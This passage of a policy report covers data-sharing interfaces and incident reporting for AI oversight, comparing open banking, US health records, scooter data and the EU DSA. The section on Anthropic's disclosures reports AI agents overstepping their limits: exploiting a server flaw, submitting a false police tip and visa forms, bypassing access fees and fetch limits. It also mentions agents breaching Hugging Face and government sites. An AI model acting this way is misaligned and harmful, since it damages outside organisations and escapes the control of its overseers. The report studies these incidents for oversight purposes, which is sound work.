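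The model version and the type of failure were enough to match the two invented overdose reports, and neither is very sensitive. The need for secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a short incident record, though it is a strong reason to refuse a permanent feed of conversations. Usage by sector is the hardest case, because the overseer needs it for the same reason a rival wants it.

### Confidentiality and redaction rules

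Article 78 of the EU AI Act already requires authorities to protect much of this information, including trade secrets and confidential business information such as source code. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

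These limits suit investigations of particular cases better than a permanent interface. A market surveillance authority can easily explain why it needs the dosing assistant's logs for November. It would struggle to show that it strictly needs monthly usage figures from every developer, or that it should keep old records in case a pattern appears later. Lawmakers who wanted a shared interface would probably have to write those purposes into the Act.

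A critic on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thinks Article 78 already favours companies too much, because regulators have to prove necessity while a company can often block access just by claiming that something is confidential. But although the article restricts what authorities may request and how they must treat it, it does not give companies a right to refuse a lawful request. The criticism also dates from July 2025, when authorities had hardly begun to use their powers over AI companies, so it is better read as a warning about delay than as a finding about how the article works in practice.

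The Act also varies disclosure by recipient. Margoni and King (2026) describe its rules for general-purpose models as tiered. The authorities receive technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive less, and the public gets only a summary of the training data.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats published and submitted documents differently. A developer may redact the safety framework and transparency reports it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a redaction hid a secret or a failure. The legal writer Andrea Martinez notes that rules of this kind cover the developer's own secrets but leave it unclear how much a developer may remove to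 protect a partner's secrets that it has promised to keep.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are not covered by the redaction rule. Instead, the law exempts them from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Access to summaries of the risks from internal use is restricted further, to staff with a specific need to know.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information when someone requests government records. In the leading case, a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year, and a grocers' association argued that competitors would exploit the figures. The Supreme Court sided with the grocers in 2019, holding that business information is confidential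 at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. An AI company's usage figures would probably pass that test if the agency made that promise when it collected them.

Exemption 3 gives firmer protection because it covers records that another statute orders agencies to withhold. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would use it to keep confidential the notices that companies send the Justice Department before agreeing to delay a model. The bill does not cover incident reports, but a law on incident reporting could use the same wording.

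### Secrets that companies already share

The companies' case often treats disclosure to an overseer as disclosure to the public, and this is its weakest point. Bank examiners read confidential loan files, and drug makers show regulators how they manufacture their products. A supplier of a drug ingredient can file its process directly with the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews it without revealing it to the company that makes the finished drug. An AI developer could similarly explain a model change to a regulator without telling the software firm or the hospital. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely give sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and outside security testers under controlled terms.

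Secrecy can also hide poor safety, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence. From a filter's settings, a competitor could learn how the filter works, and an overseer could learn whether the company loosened it the week before an incident. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. If the company alone decides what is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting a good method or concealing a bad one.

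But an assurance that only a regulator will see the data does not guarantee secrecy, because regulators can be hacked. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. Some later appeared online, and the agency said the thieves had altered part of the correspondence before publishing it. Governments now also face attacks from AI systems. Goyal and colleagues cite the breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents. An agency whose public website is vulnerable may still guard its investigation files well, but a company has reason to want proof of that before it connects its systems.

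These breaches are a better reason to collect less data and leave bulky records with their owners than to give overseers nothing. Technical protections might reduce the risk further. Companies are also vulnerable to theft, so data is not safe just because they keep all of it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Rival developers already exchange some safety information. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, after working with their lawyers for about a year on its scope and legal protections. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attackers' methods; and dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for listed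 safety and security purposes. For example, a member that learned of a new jailbreak could test its own model against it, but could not use the information to make its product more attractive.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May the Forum was reporting concrete improvements at member companies, without naming any or stating how often members shared information.

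Distillation is the best-documented use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect it. Competition law limited this exchange. Meserole testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security.

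The agreement is good evidence that competitors can share technical warnings without sharing their commercial data, but poor evidence that voluntary sharing is enough. The Forum depends on the industry's support, and its members do not include SpaceX's AI division or smaller developers. The full text of the agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell what happens to a member that does not report a serious flaw. The agreement had covered autonomous behaviour for more than a year, but it did not bring to light the incidents that developers found only after the Hugging Face breach.

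Some supporters of more information sharing want Congress to remove the legal doubt. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies that share information about listed AI security risks in good faith, and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) lists Google as a backer. The bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information, and a company relying on the bill would have to prove that its purpose was almost entirely security. The listed risks include a model escaping its developer's control, so the bill would probably cover warnings about an event like the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover reports of a wrong dose in a hospital.

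A Just Security article by people who helped shape the bill argues that guidance from federal agencies would be too weak because it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. It cites cybersecurity, where the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of threat information, but Congress still had to pass a law the following year. Commenting in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

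The Chamber had asked about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Such agreements restrict competition far more directly than jailbreak warnings do. For warnings alone, guidance and a narrow list of permitted data might be enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

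Overseers have a different concern about the Forum's model. The Forum recommends that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because such a duty would make companies share less with one another. That is probably true of companies that fear penalties. But without that duty, six developers could know about the same dangerous flaw for months while the responsible regulator had no record of it.

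## Whether the precedents in banking, health care and online platforms carry over

The members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to share with one another. In other fields, governments require organizations to give outsiders data in a set form. These rules cover British and European banks, American hospitals, scooter firms in Los Angeles and the largest online platforms in the EU. Banks and hospitals send data where a customer or patient wants it to go, while scooter firms and platforms send it to people who are checking on them. The second arrangement is much closer to what a shared interface for AI would do.

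### Open banking

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that large banks kept their customers too easily, because few people compared accounts or switched. Its remedy was open banking, and a 2017 order made the nine largest banks build and pay for a common API, which launched on 13 January 2018, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026). At about the same time, the EU's second payment services directive (PSD2) required all banks with online payment accounts to let licensed outside firms read an account or start a payment from it, if the customer agreed.

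A British firm that wants to offer a budgeting app first needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority, which then supervises it. The firm joins a directory and uses a digital certificate to prove its identity to the banks. When a customer connects an account, the app sends her to her bank's login page. She logs in and picks the accounts to share, and the bank gives the app a token, a string of characters that stands for her permission. The app presents the token with each request, and she can cancel the token at any time.

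Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK standard, counted 88 account providers and 238 third-party firms in August 2026. In September the banks answered 2.92 billion calls successfully, with an average response time of 327 milliseconds. The success rate was 99.52%, so about 14 million calls failed. Payment Expert (2025) reported 2.08 billion successful calls in October 2025, which means the monthly number grew by about 40% in eleven months.

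Much of the traffic through the UK's open banking interface is software checking accounts in the background. In June 2026, Open Banking Limited recorded 2.81 billion calls and 18.81 million user connections, or about five calls per connection per day. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* explains that someone with linked accounts at two brands counts as two connections, so the number of people is smaller. Customers also made 40 million payments through the system that month. The interface plainly works, but these figures don't show that banks now compete harder for customers, which was the CMA's aim.

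Banks resisted mostly by being slow. Five of the nine banks missed the launch date and got extra time. PSD2 required banks to provide an interface but did not set a common standard, so groups of European banks wrote several. Some banks made customers log in repeatedly, or type in their account numbers, before an app could connect. The European Banking Authority listed such steps as obstacles in 2020 and in 2021 told national regulators to have them removed.

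Under PSD2's technical standards, a bank's API must be as fast and as available as the website its customers use, and the bank must publish the figures. If the API falls short, outside firms may connect through the customer website instead, unless the bank has an exemption. In the UK, anyone can compare the banks by name. Payment Expert reports that in October 2025 AIB Group took 100 milliseconds to respond on average and Coutts took more than 700.

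### US health records and information blocking

By the mid-2010s nearly all American hospitals kept electronic records, but patients who changed doctors often still had to carry a printout. Hospitals and their software suppliers had little reason to make it easier for patients or customers to leave. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required makers of certified record software to offer an API usable "without special effort". It also banned information blocking, which is any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban covers health care providers, makers of certified software and the networks that pass records between them. Exceptions let them refuse requests for reasons such as privacy, security or the risk of harm to a patient.

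The API uses a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR divides a medical record into units called resources, each with its own address. A prescription is one kind of resource, and a measurement such as a blood test or a body weight is another. With a patient's permission, an app can request every body weight recorded since January and get a list in the same layout from any hospital.

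The hospital's overdose shows why the details of such a standard matter. FHIR's basic format for a measurement has an optional field for the unit, because the standard has to suit many countries and uses. American rules rely on stricter versions, called profiles, and the profile for body weight makes the unit compulsory. A hospital system that followed the profile would have sent "154" together with "pounds". The government's certification programme uses software to test whether a supplier's API follows the profiles, rather than relying on the supplier's own claim.

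By 2022, roughly two in three hospitals offered patients access through apps that used FHIR. Federal surveys found that about 65% of Americans looked at their records online in 2024, up from about 25% ten years earlier. But fewer than one in ten used an app to combine records from different providers, so patients have gained much more from seeing their records than from moving them.

Resistance began before the detailed rules were final. In January 2020 the chief executive of Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software, urged hospital leaders to sign a letter opposing them. Epic warned that apps could misuse patients' data, including information about their relatives. The concern was fair, since most consumer apps fall outside the main health privacy law, but Epic also had a commercial interest in opposing rules that would make it easier for its customers to buy from other suppliers.

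A later case was less ambiguous. Real Time Medical Systems analyses nursing-home records to spot patients who are getting sicker. PointClickCare, which supplies the record software and sells a competing product, began showing Real Time's automated accounts CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), some of them unsolvable. PointClickCare said the automated traffic was slowing its system and was a security risk. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped PointClickCare from blocking Real Time.

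Official enforcement took much longer. Congress set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for software makers and networks in 2016, but the rule needed to impose them took effect only in September 2023. A rule on penalties for providers followed in 2024. The government received more than a thousand complaints, mostly about providers. By September 2025, when it promised a crackdown, it had announced no penalties.

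### Scooters in Los Angeles

In 2018 companies were leaving thousands of electric scooters on American pavements, and cities could not reliably count them. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation wrote the Mobility Data Specification (MDS) and required permit holders to use it. Eight companies took part in the programme's first full year, with permission for more than 30,000 vehicles.

One MDS API lets the city query a company's past trips, and another lets the company's computers notify the city whenever someone rents, parks or removes a scooter. The illustrative design for AI uses the same two methods, query and push. A third part of MDS lets the city publish its rules, such as speed limits and no-parking zones, in a form that the companies' software can read. A trip record contains the vehicle's number, the route, and the times and places where the trip began and ended, but not the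 rider's name.

The city wanted the data to check that companies kept to their fleet limits, served poorer districts and cleared away badly parked scooters. More than a hundred other cities have since adopted the standard, and a non-profit foundation now maintains it. This is good evidence that a regulator can write a schema and get competing companies to use it within months. It is much less clear whether the data made the streets safer.

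Uber objected most strongly. Its scooter and bicycle business, Jump, refused to send live locations, arguing that the city could use them to follow individual riders. Los Angeles suspended Jump's permit in late 2019, and a hearing officer sided with the city. Uber sued in March 2020 but dropped the case after handing Jump over to a competitor, Lime.

In June 2020 two riders also sued, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They argued that collecting everyone's routes amounted to a search without a warrant. As with patients' records, removing names gives limited protection. In a 2013 study of mobile phone records, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million people. Scooter records are somewhat safer, because they do not link one rider's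 separate trips. But a single trip from a house to an abortion clinic may identify the rider to anyone who knows who lives there.

The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the riders' case in May 2022. It reasoned that riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company and so cannot expect it to stay private. A court might see a conversation with an AI system differently, since American courts have protected the contents of emails even when a provider stores them. An AI regulator could therefore rely on the Los Angeles ruling to collect counts and times of use, but probably not the text of prompts.

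The city also had leverage that few AI regulators have, because it controlled the streets and a company could not do business there without a permit. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot take a model off the market when its developer sends bad data.

### The Digital Services Act's public data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It provides data through three channels: a public database of moderation decisions, access to public posts for researchers, and access to internal data for researchers a regulator has vetted. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

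The moderation database is the closest existing thing to a shared interface. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must send the European Commission a record of what it did, on what grounds, and whether software made the decision. Only small firms are exempt. Platforms can submit records automatically through an API. The European Commission (2025) says the database tracks moderation decisions almost in real time and has a dashboard and a separate API for research.

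Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed the database's first 100 days, in late 2023, when the eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million records. The platforms used a single schema to submit about 3.5 million records a day, far more than any AI incident system would have to handle. But the records were often inconsistent. Some contradicted the platforms' own transparency reports, a problem that was worst at X, and parts of the schema did not fit what platforms needed to report.

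The vast majority of records also cite a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law. That may often be accurate, but it is also safer for the company, because calling a post illegal invites questions about how long it stayed up. A company filling in the "cause" field of an AI incident report would have a similar reason to choose the vaguest option.

Under Article 40(12) of the Act, researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, but X turned many of them away. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act in December 2025, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low limits on the amount of data and the length of access, and barred researchers from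 collecting posts themselves. It had also argued that the data were confidential, while selling equivalent access to anyone who would pay $5,000 a month.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised free access and faster decisions, and has six months to deliver them before an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to arrange the audit. That worry was reasonable, because X received the only critical report in the Act's first round of risk audits and then switched to another auditor, according to Bekavac and Palmieri.

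Other companies have fought the Act in court. Zalando and Amazon both challenged their designation as very large platforms, lost, and appealed. Amazon won a temporary order delaying its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it. Peers also lists several pornography sites that have brought cases. Meta and TikTok set up research APIs, but in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that both companies gave researchers inadequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

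Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much those two APIs leave out. They ran sockpuppets, which are researcher-controlled accounts that imitate ordinary users, on Instagram before the 2024 American election and on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. They saved everything the platforms sent to these accounts over more than 200 hours of swiping, including data never shown on screen. Then they requested the same posts, more than 4,000 of them, through the research APIs.

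| | What users' devices received | What the research API left out |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts | Every post in the Explore feed | 49% of them, because the posters had too few followers |
| Instagram data per post | 236 fields | 136 fields |
| TikTok posts | Every post in the For You feed | 18–23% within weeks, and about twice that share for political posts |
| TikTok data per post | 186 fields | 154 fields |

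The missing fields included labels from moderators and flags showing that the platform had made a post less visible. Many of the missing TikTok posts had broken the platform's rules, and some had reached millions of viewers before they disappeared. Researchers studying harmful content therefore lose the posts that matter most to them. Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a few viral posts could use up that limit.

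Two accounts that sought out politics are not a fair sample of what people see. On Instagram, the researchers had to match posts without a shared identifier, so they may have missed a few that were available. Both companies have since changed their rules. Still, the largest gap does not depend on this matching, because the follower threshold was Instagram's own written rule.

### What vetted researchers have received

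Article 40(4) goes further and covers data that platforms do not publish, such as how they rank posts or the results of their experiments on users. The national regulator where the platform is based makes the final decision on access. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions, which include belonging to a research organisation, being independent of commercial interests, protecting the data, requesting no more than the project needs and publishing the results free of charge.

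If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request on the researcher's behalf. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, such as other data that would answer the same question, and the regulator decides. The platform can therefore cite trade secrets to negotiate the form of access, but not to veto it. This is probably the most useful provision in the four regimes for someone designing access to AI companies' data.

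The procedure has hardly been used so far. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied for TikTok data that day through the Dutch regulator. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Two team members had taken part in a pilot that discussed how the procedure should work, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the rejection.

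Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a lecture that regulators had not approved any application, according to Bruns's summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

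By contrast, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, though they may mean that it has applied. Weller's account is safer to follow because it is slightly later and fits what the Commission said in May. Either way, nearly a year after the portal opened, researchers had received almost nothing through the channel that matters most for internal data.

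The platforms are only partly to blame for this. Regulators put several rounds of questions to applicants, and a study that compares three platforms needs three applications. But researchers also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, which Weller called highly superficial so far. The European Commission's detailed rules say that a catalogue need not be exhaustive and that researchers may request data it does not list, which helps only those who can guess what else exists.

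On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these rules, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). OpenAI has to comply by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, and that nobody has settled how far the rules apply to conversations that involve no search.

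Researchers will probably get less from public data on ChatGPT than on Instagram, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. They will have to get most of what they want through the vetted channel. Even if that channel starts to work, it is meant for research on broad risks, such as those to elections or children. A regulator could not use it to learn about the hospital's dosing assistant, which is separate from ChatGPT's website.

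### How AI compares

The table compares the four regimes with AI on five points. Its entries are judgements, and the AI column covers both incident records and usage data.

| | Open banking | US health records | Los Angeles scooters | DSA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data is it? | The customer's | The patient's | The company's, about riders' trips | The platform's, about users and its own decisions | Split among users, deployers, hosts and developers |
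| Who gains from the transfer? | The customer and the app she chose | The patient and her next doctor | The city | Researchers, regulators and the public | Overseers, the public and other users of the same model |
| Were the records already standard? | Largely | Partly: shared codes, but different software | No, but they were simple | No | No |
| Can the data incriminate their holder? | Rarely | Sometimes, in a malpractice claim | Yes: too many scooters, or scooters in the wrong place | Yes: breaches of the Act | Yes, incident reports above all |
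| Can one leak harm the holder's market position? | No | Rarely | Somewhat: shows where demand is | Yes for ranking and experiments | Yes for system prompts and usage by sector; hardly for a short incident record |

The first two rows matter most. In banking and health care, someone outside the company, the customer or patient, wants the data shared and has a right to them. That person's permission resolves most of the privacy concerns. Customers and patients also check the data simply by using them. If a rent payment is missing from a customer's budgeting app, she notices and complains. The app's maker complains too, because it loses customers when a bank's API fails.

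When a company sends data to an overseer, nobody is in a position to notice what is missing. A regulator that receives 40 incident reports cannot tell that there should have been 60. Instagram's follower threshold hid half the posts from researchers, and measuring the gap required a set of fake accounts built for the purpose. The problem is at least as bad for AI, because researchers can check a public feed themselves but not a hospital's conversations with its software.

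Banks had commercial reasons to resist open banking, which makes it easier for customers to leave, as the CMA intended. But banks lose those customers through the system's intended use rather than through leaks. One customer's bank statement reveals nothing about how the bank prices loans, so leaking it hurts the customer and perhaps the bank's reputation. A leaked system prompt, by contrast, can give a rival much of a product. The comparison with banking therefore fails on commercial secrecy, at least for prompts, conversations and usage figures.

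The scooter case is a closer precedent on this point than it might seem. Trip data show where demand is, much as data on usage by sector do for AI, and scooter firms competed fiercely. They still gave the data to a city that also licensed their rivals. But they shared it with one regulator, not with each other, and scooter trip data go out of date quickly.

### What carries over and what does not

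Common formats carry over, but experience with FHIR, the health care standard, shows that a format meant to suit everybody leaves too much optional. An AI schema would therefore need profiles for particular uses. Every profile would require the model version, and the one for hospitals might also require the dose, the weight and its unit. Regulators should supply software that tests companies' interfaces, as the American health programme does. If the law demands an interface but leaves each industry group to design its own, the result can be several different standards, as happened in European banking.

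Accreditation carries over too, and banking is a better precedent for it than the DSA. The Financial Conduct Authority vets a firm once, lets it connect to any bank, and continues to supervise it. The DSA vets each research project separately, which has produced a queue. An AI auditor could likewise qualify once, as in banking, and then state a purpose with each query, which the interface would log. The vetting would have to be stricter than for a budgeting app, because an app can access only the accounts of people who signed up for it, whereas an auditor might have access to records from every hospital that uses a model.

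Standards for speed and availability are easy to copy, but standards for completeness are harder. TikTok's research API, for example, could respond in 100 milliseconds and still omit 83% of the fields. To check completeness, an overseer of AI companies could borrow the sockpuppet method by opening ordinary customer accounts, sending test requests and later asking the company for its records of them. If a request is missing or has the wrong model version, the logs are unreliable. This would test whether a company keeps and hands over its logs, but not whether it recognises and reports real incidents.

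Penalties for a poor interface also carry over, but they have to come soon enough to have an effect. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, and X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan. Many AI models are released and withdrawn within that period. Los Angeles got further by suspending a permit. PSD2's fallback may be the neatest solution, because a bank with a bad API has to give outsiders access by another route. Under an AI equivalent, a company whose interface failed its tests would have to admit investigators on site until it fixed the interface.

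Collecting some usage figures may not require an interface. Stein and colleagues note that a survey may be enough to measure how widely people use AI, and the US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI. They also warn against promising companies complete secrecy in return for data. Regulators in other industries who made this promise ended up with conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

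Customer consent carries over least well, though it still has some use. In the overdose case, the hospital has good reason to want the facts, and the software firm is the cloud provider's customer. A rule modelled on open banking could let the firm tell the cloud provider to send the stored prompt, with the patient's details removed, directly to an investigator before the 30 days ran out. The firm might not want to do so if it suspected its own instructions were at fault, so the hospital would need a contractual right to insist. Such an arrangement would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were working for OpenAI and no customer had a record to hand over or a reason to ask for one.

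## Whether companies report their own failures

A shared interface can carry only what companies notice and enter, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it. Sometimes only the company can notice a failure. For example, the Philadelphia police's system marked the false homicide tip from Anthropic's model as spam, and the State Department never processed the visa applications. If Anthropic had not disclosed these incidents, the public would probably never have heard of them.

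### What Anthropic disclosed in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations in its public report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials in Washington and Philadelphia identified some of the organisations.

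The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Another developer running similar tasks could add a rule against submitting forms in a few minutes if it heard about the problem.

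Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, although a detective might have followed up the tip if it had not gone to spam. None of the legal triggers in the EU or the states clearly covers these events. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, also published voluntary reports in 2026. Such reports show that some organisations will disclose failures without a legal duty, but not how many others found failures and did not disclose them.

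### Slow detection and slow notification

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic first had to find the incident in its own records and then tell the police, and each step was delayed for a different reason. The table separates the two delays for the incidents with known dates.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Affected party told | Time to detect | Time to notify |
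|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | Four to five months | One to three weeks |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | Up to two months | One to three weeks |
| Intrusion into an outside company's system | January | August or early September | By 9 September | Six to eight months | Under six weeks |

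An interface could shorten the delays in the last column. If Anthropic had sent a standard notice on the day it found the tip, the police would still have waited 72 days to hear, instead of 81.

Detection was slow because Anthropic had to search a very large number of records. After the Hugging Face attack, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three intrusions into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used an AI agent to speed up the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that contained the January intrusion. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them,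 about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

On 9 September, Anthropic announced that the wider search had found no other case of similar or worse severity. It found the false tip 19 days later. The two facts are compatible because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than an intrusion, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own judgement of severity. There were many possible cases, with OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*).

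An interface could speed up detection in one situation, when a second company has the same problem. Once Anthropic had reported the visa forms, an overseer could have asked every developer whether its agents had submitted forms on government websites since May. The first discovery of a problem would still depend on somebody at the first company looking for it.

Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident give it no reason to look for incidents. American health privacy law handles this better by treating a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that kept its transcripts but never searched them could miss the deadline for an incident it never found.

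### Four systems for reporting failures

Other industries have tried several combinations of duty, secrecy and protection.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | FDA device reports | Federal crash order for automated vehicles | Automated Indicator Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff | Manufacturers, hospitals and the public | Vehicle makers and operators | Companies and government agencies |
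| Compulsory? | No | Yes, except for the public | Yes | No |
| Who can read the reports | NASA; others see anonymous versions | Everyone, with some details removed | The regulator; the public sees a version with gaps | Participants |
| Protection for the reporter | No penalty for most accidental violations | A report is not an admission of fault | None | Protection from lawsuits over sharing |
| Volume | About 100,000 reports a year | More than 2 million reports a year | 522 crashes from July 2021 to mid-May 2022 | 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020 |

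The aviation reporting system grew out of a crash. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year.

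A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude has ten days to send NASA a report. NASA detaches the strip with her name on it, stamps it with the date and returns it to her. If the FAA later opens a case, she can show it the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

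The offer is attractive because the FAA might learn of the mistake anyway, for instance from radar. A pilot who was sure nobody had noticed would gain much less from reporting. NASA also warns that its counts show only the minimum number of errors.

### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Since 2014 the FDA has also published the reports through openFDA, a free API. A researcher can request every report from 2025 that mentions a particular insulin pump and receive them in a standard format within seconds.

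The FDA's public database of medical device reports is the nearest thing to a public incident interface. It works well as software, but the data that goes into it is much worse. In 1986 Congress's auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to report. But for about two decades the FDA let some manufacturers send certain reports in summary form to a separate database that the public could not see. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports about surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. The agency then ended the programme and released millions of records.

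Late reports are easier to count than failures that companies never report. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million reports from manufacturers between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. Most of the rest lacked a usable date. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could have reduced lateness considerably by pursuing only those three.

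The FDA's database also covers AI devices, and Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked up about 950 that the agency had authorised by 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and the researchers concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing the devices' safety. Some of the hundreds of other products probably had faults that went unreported, plausibly because doctors often do not recognise a wrong answer from software as a device failure.

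Even reports filed on time could arrive too late to explain the overdose in the hospital example. The hospital noticed the bleeding on 5 November. If this was a serious injury, the hospital had until about 20 November to tell the software firm, which then had until about 20 December to tell the FDA. The cloud provider's copy of the prompt would have expired on 3 December, before the firm's deadline.

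### Crashes of automated vehicles

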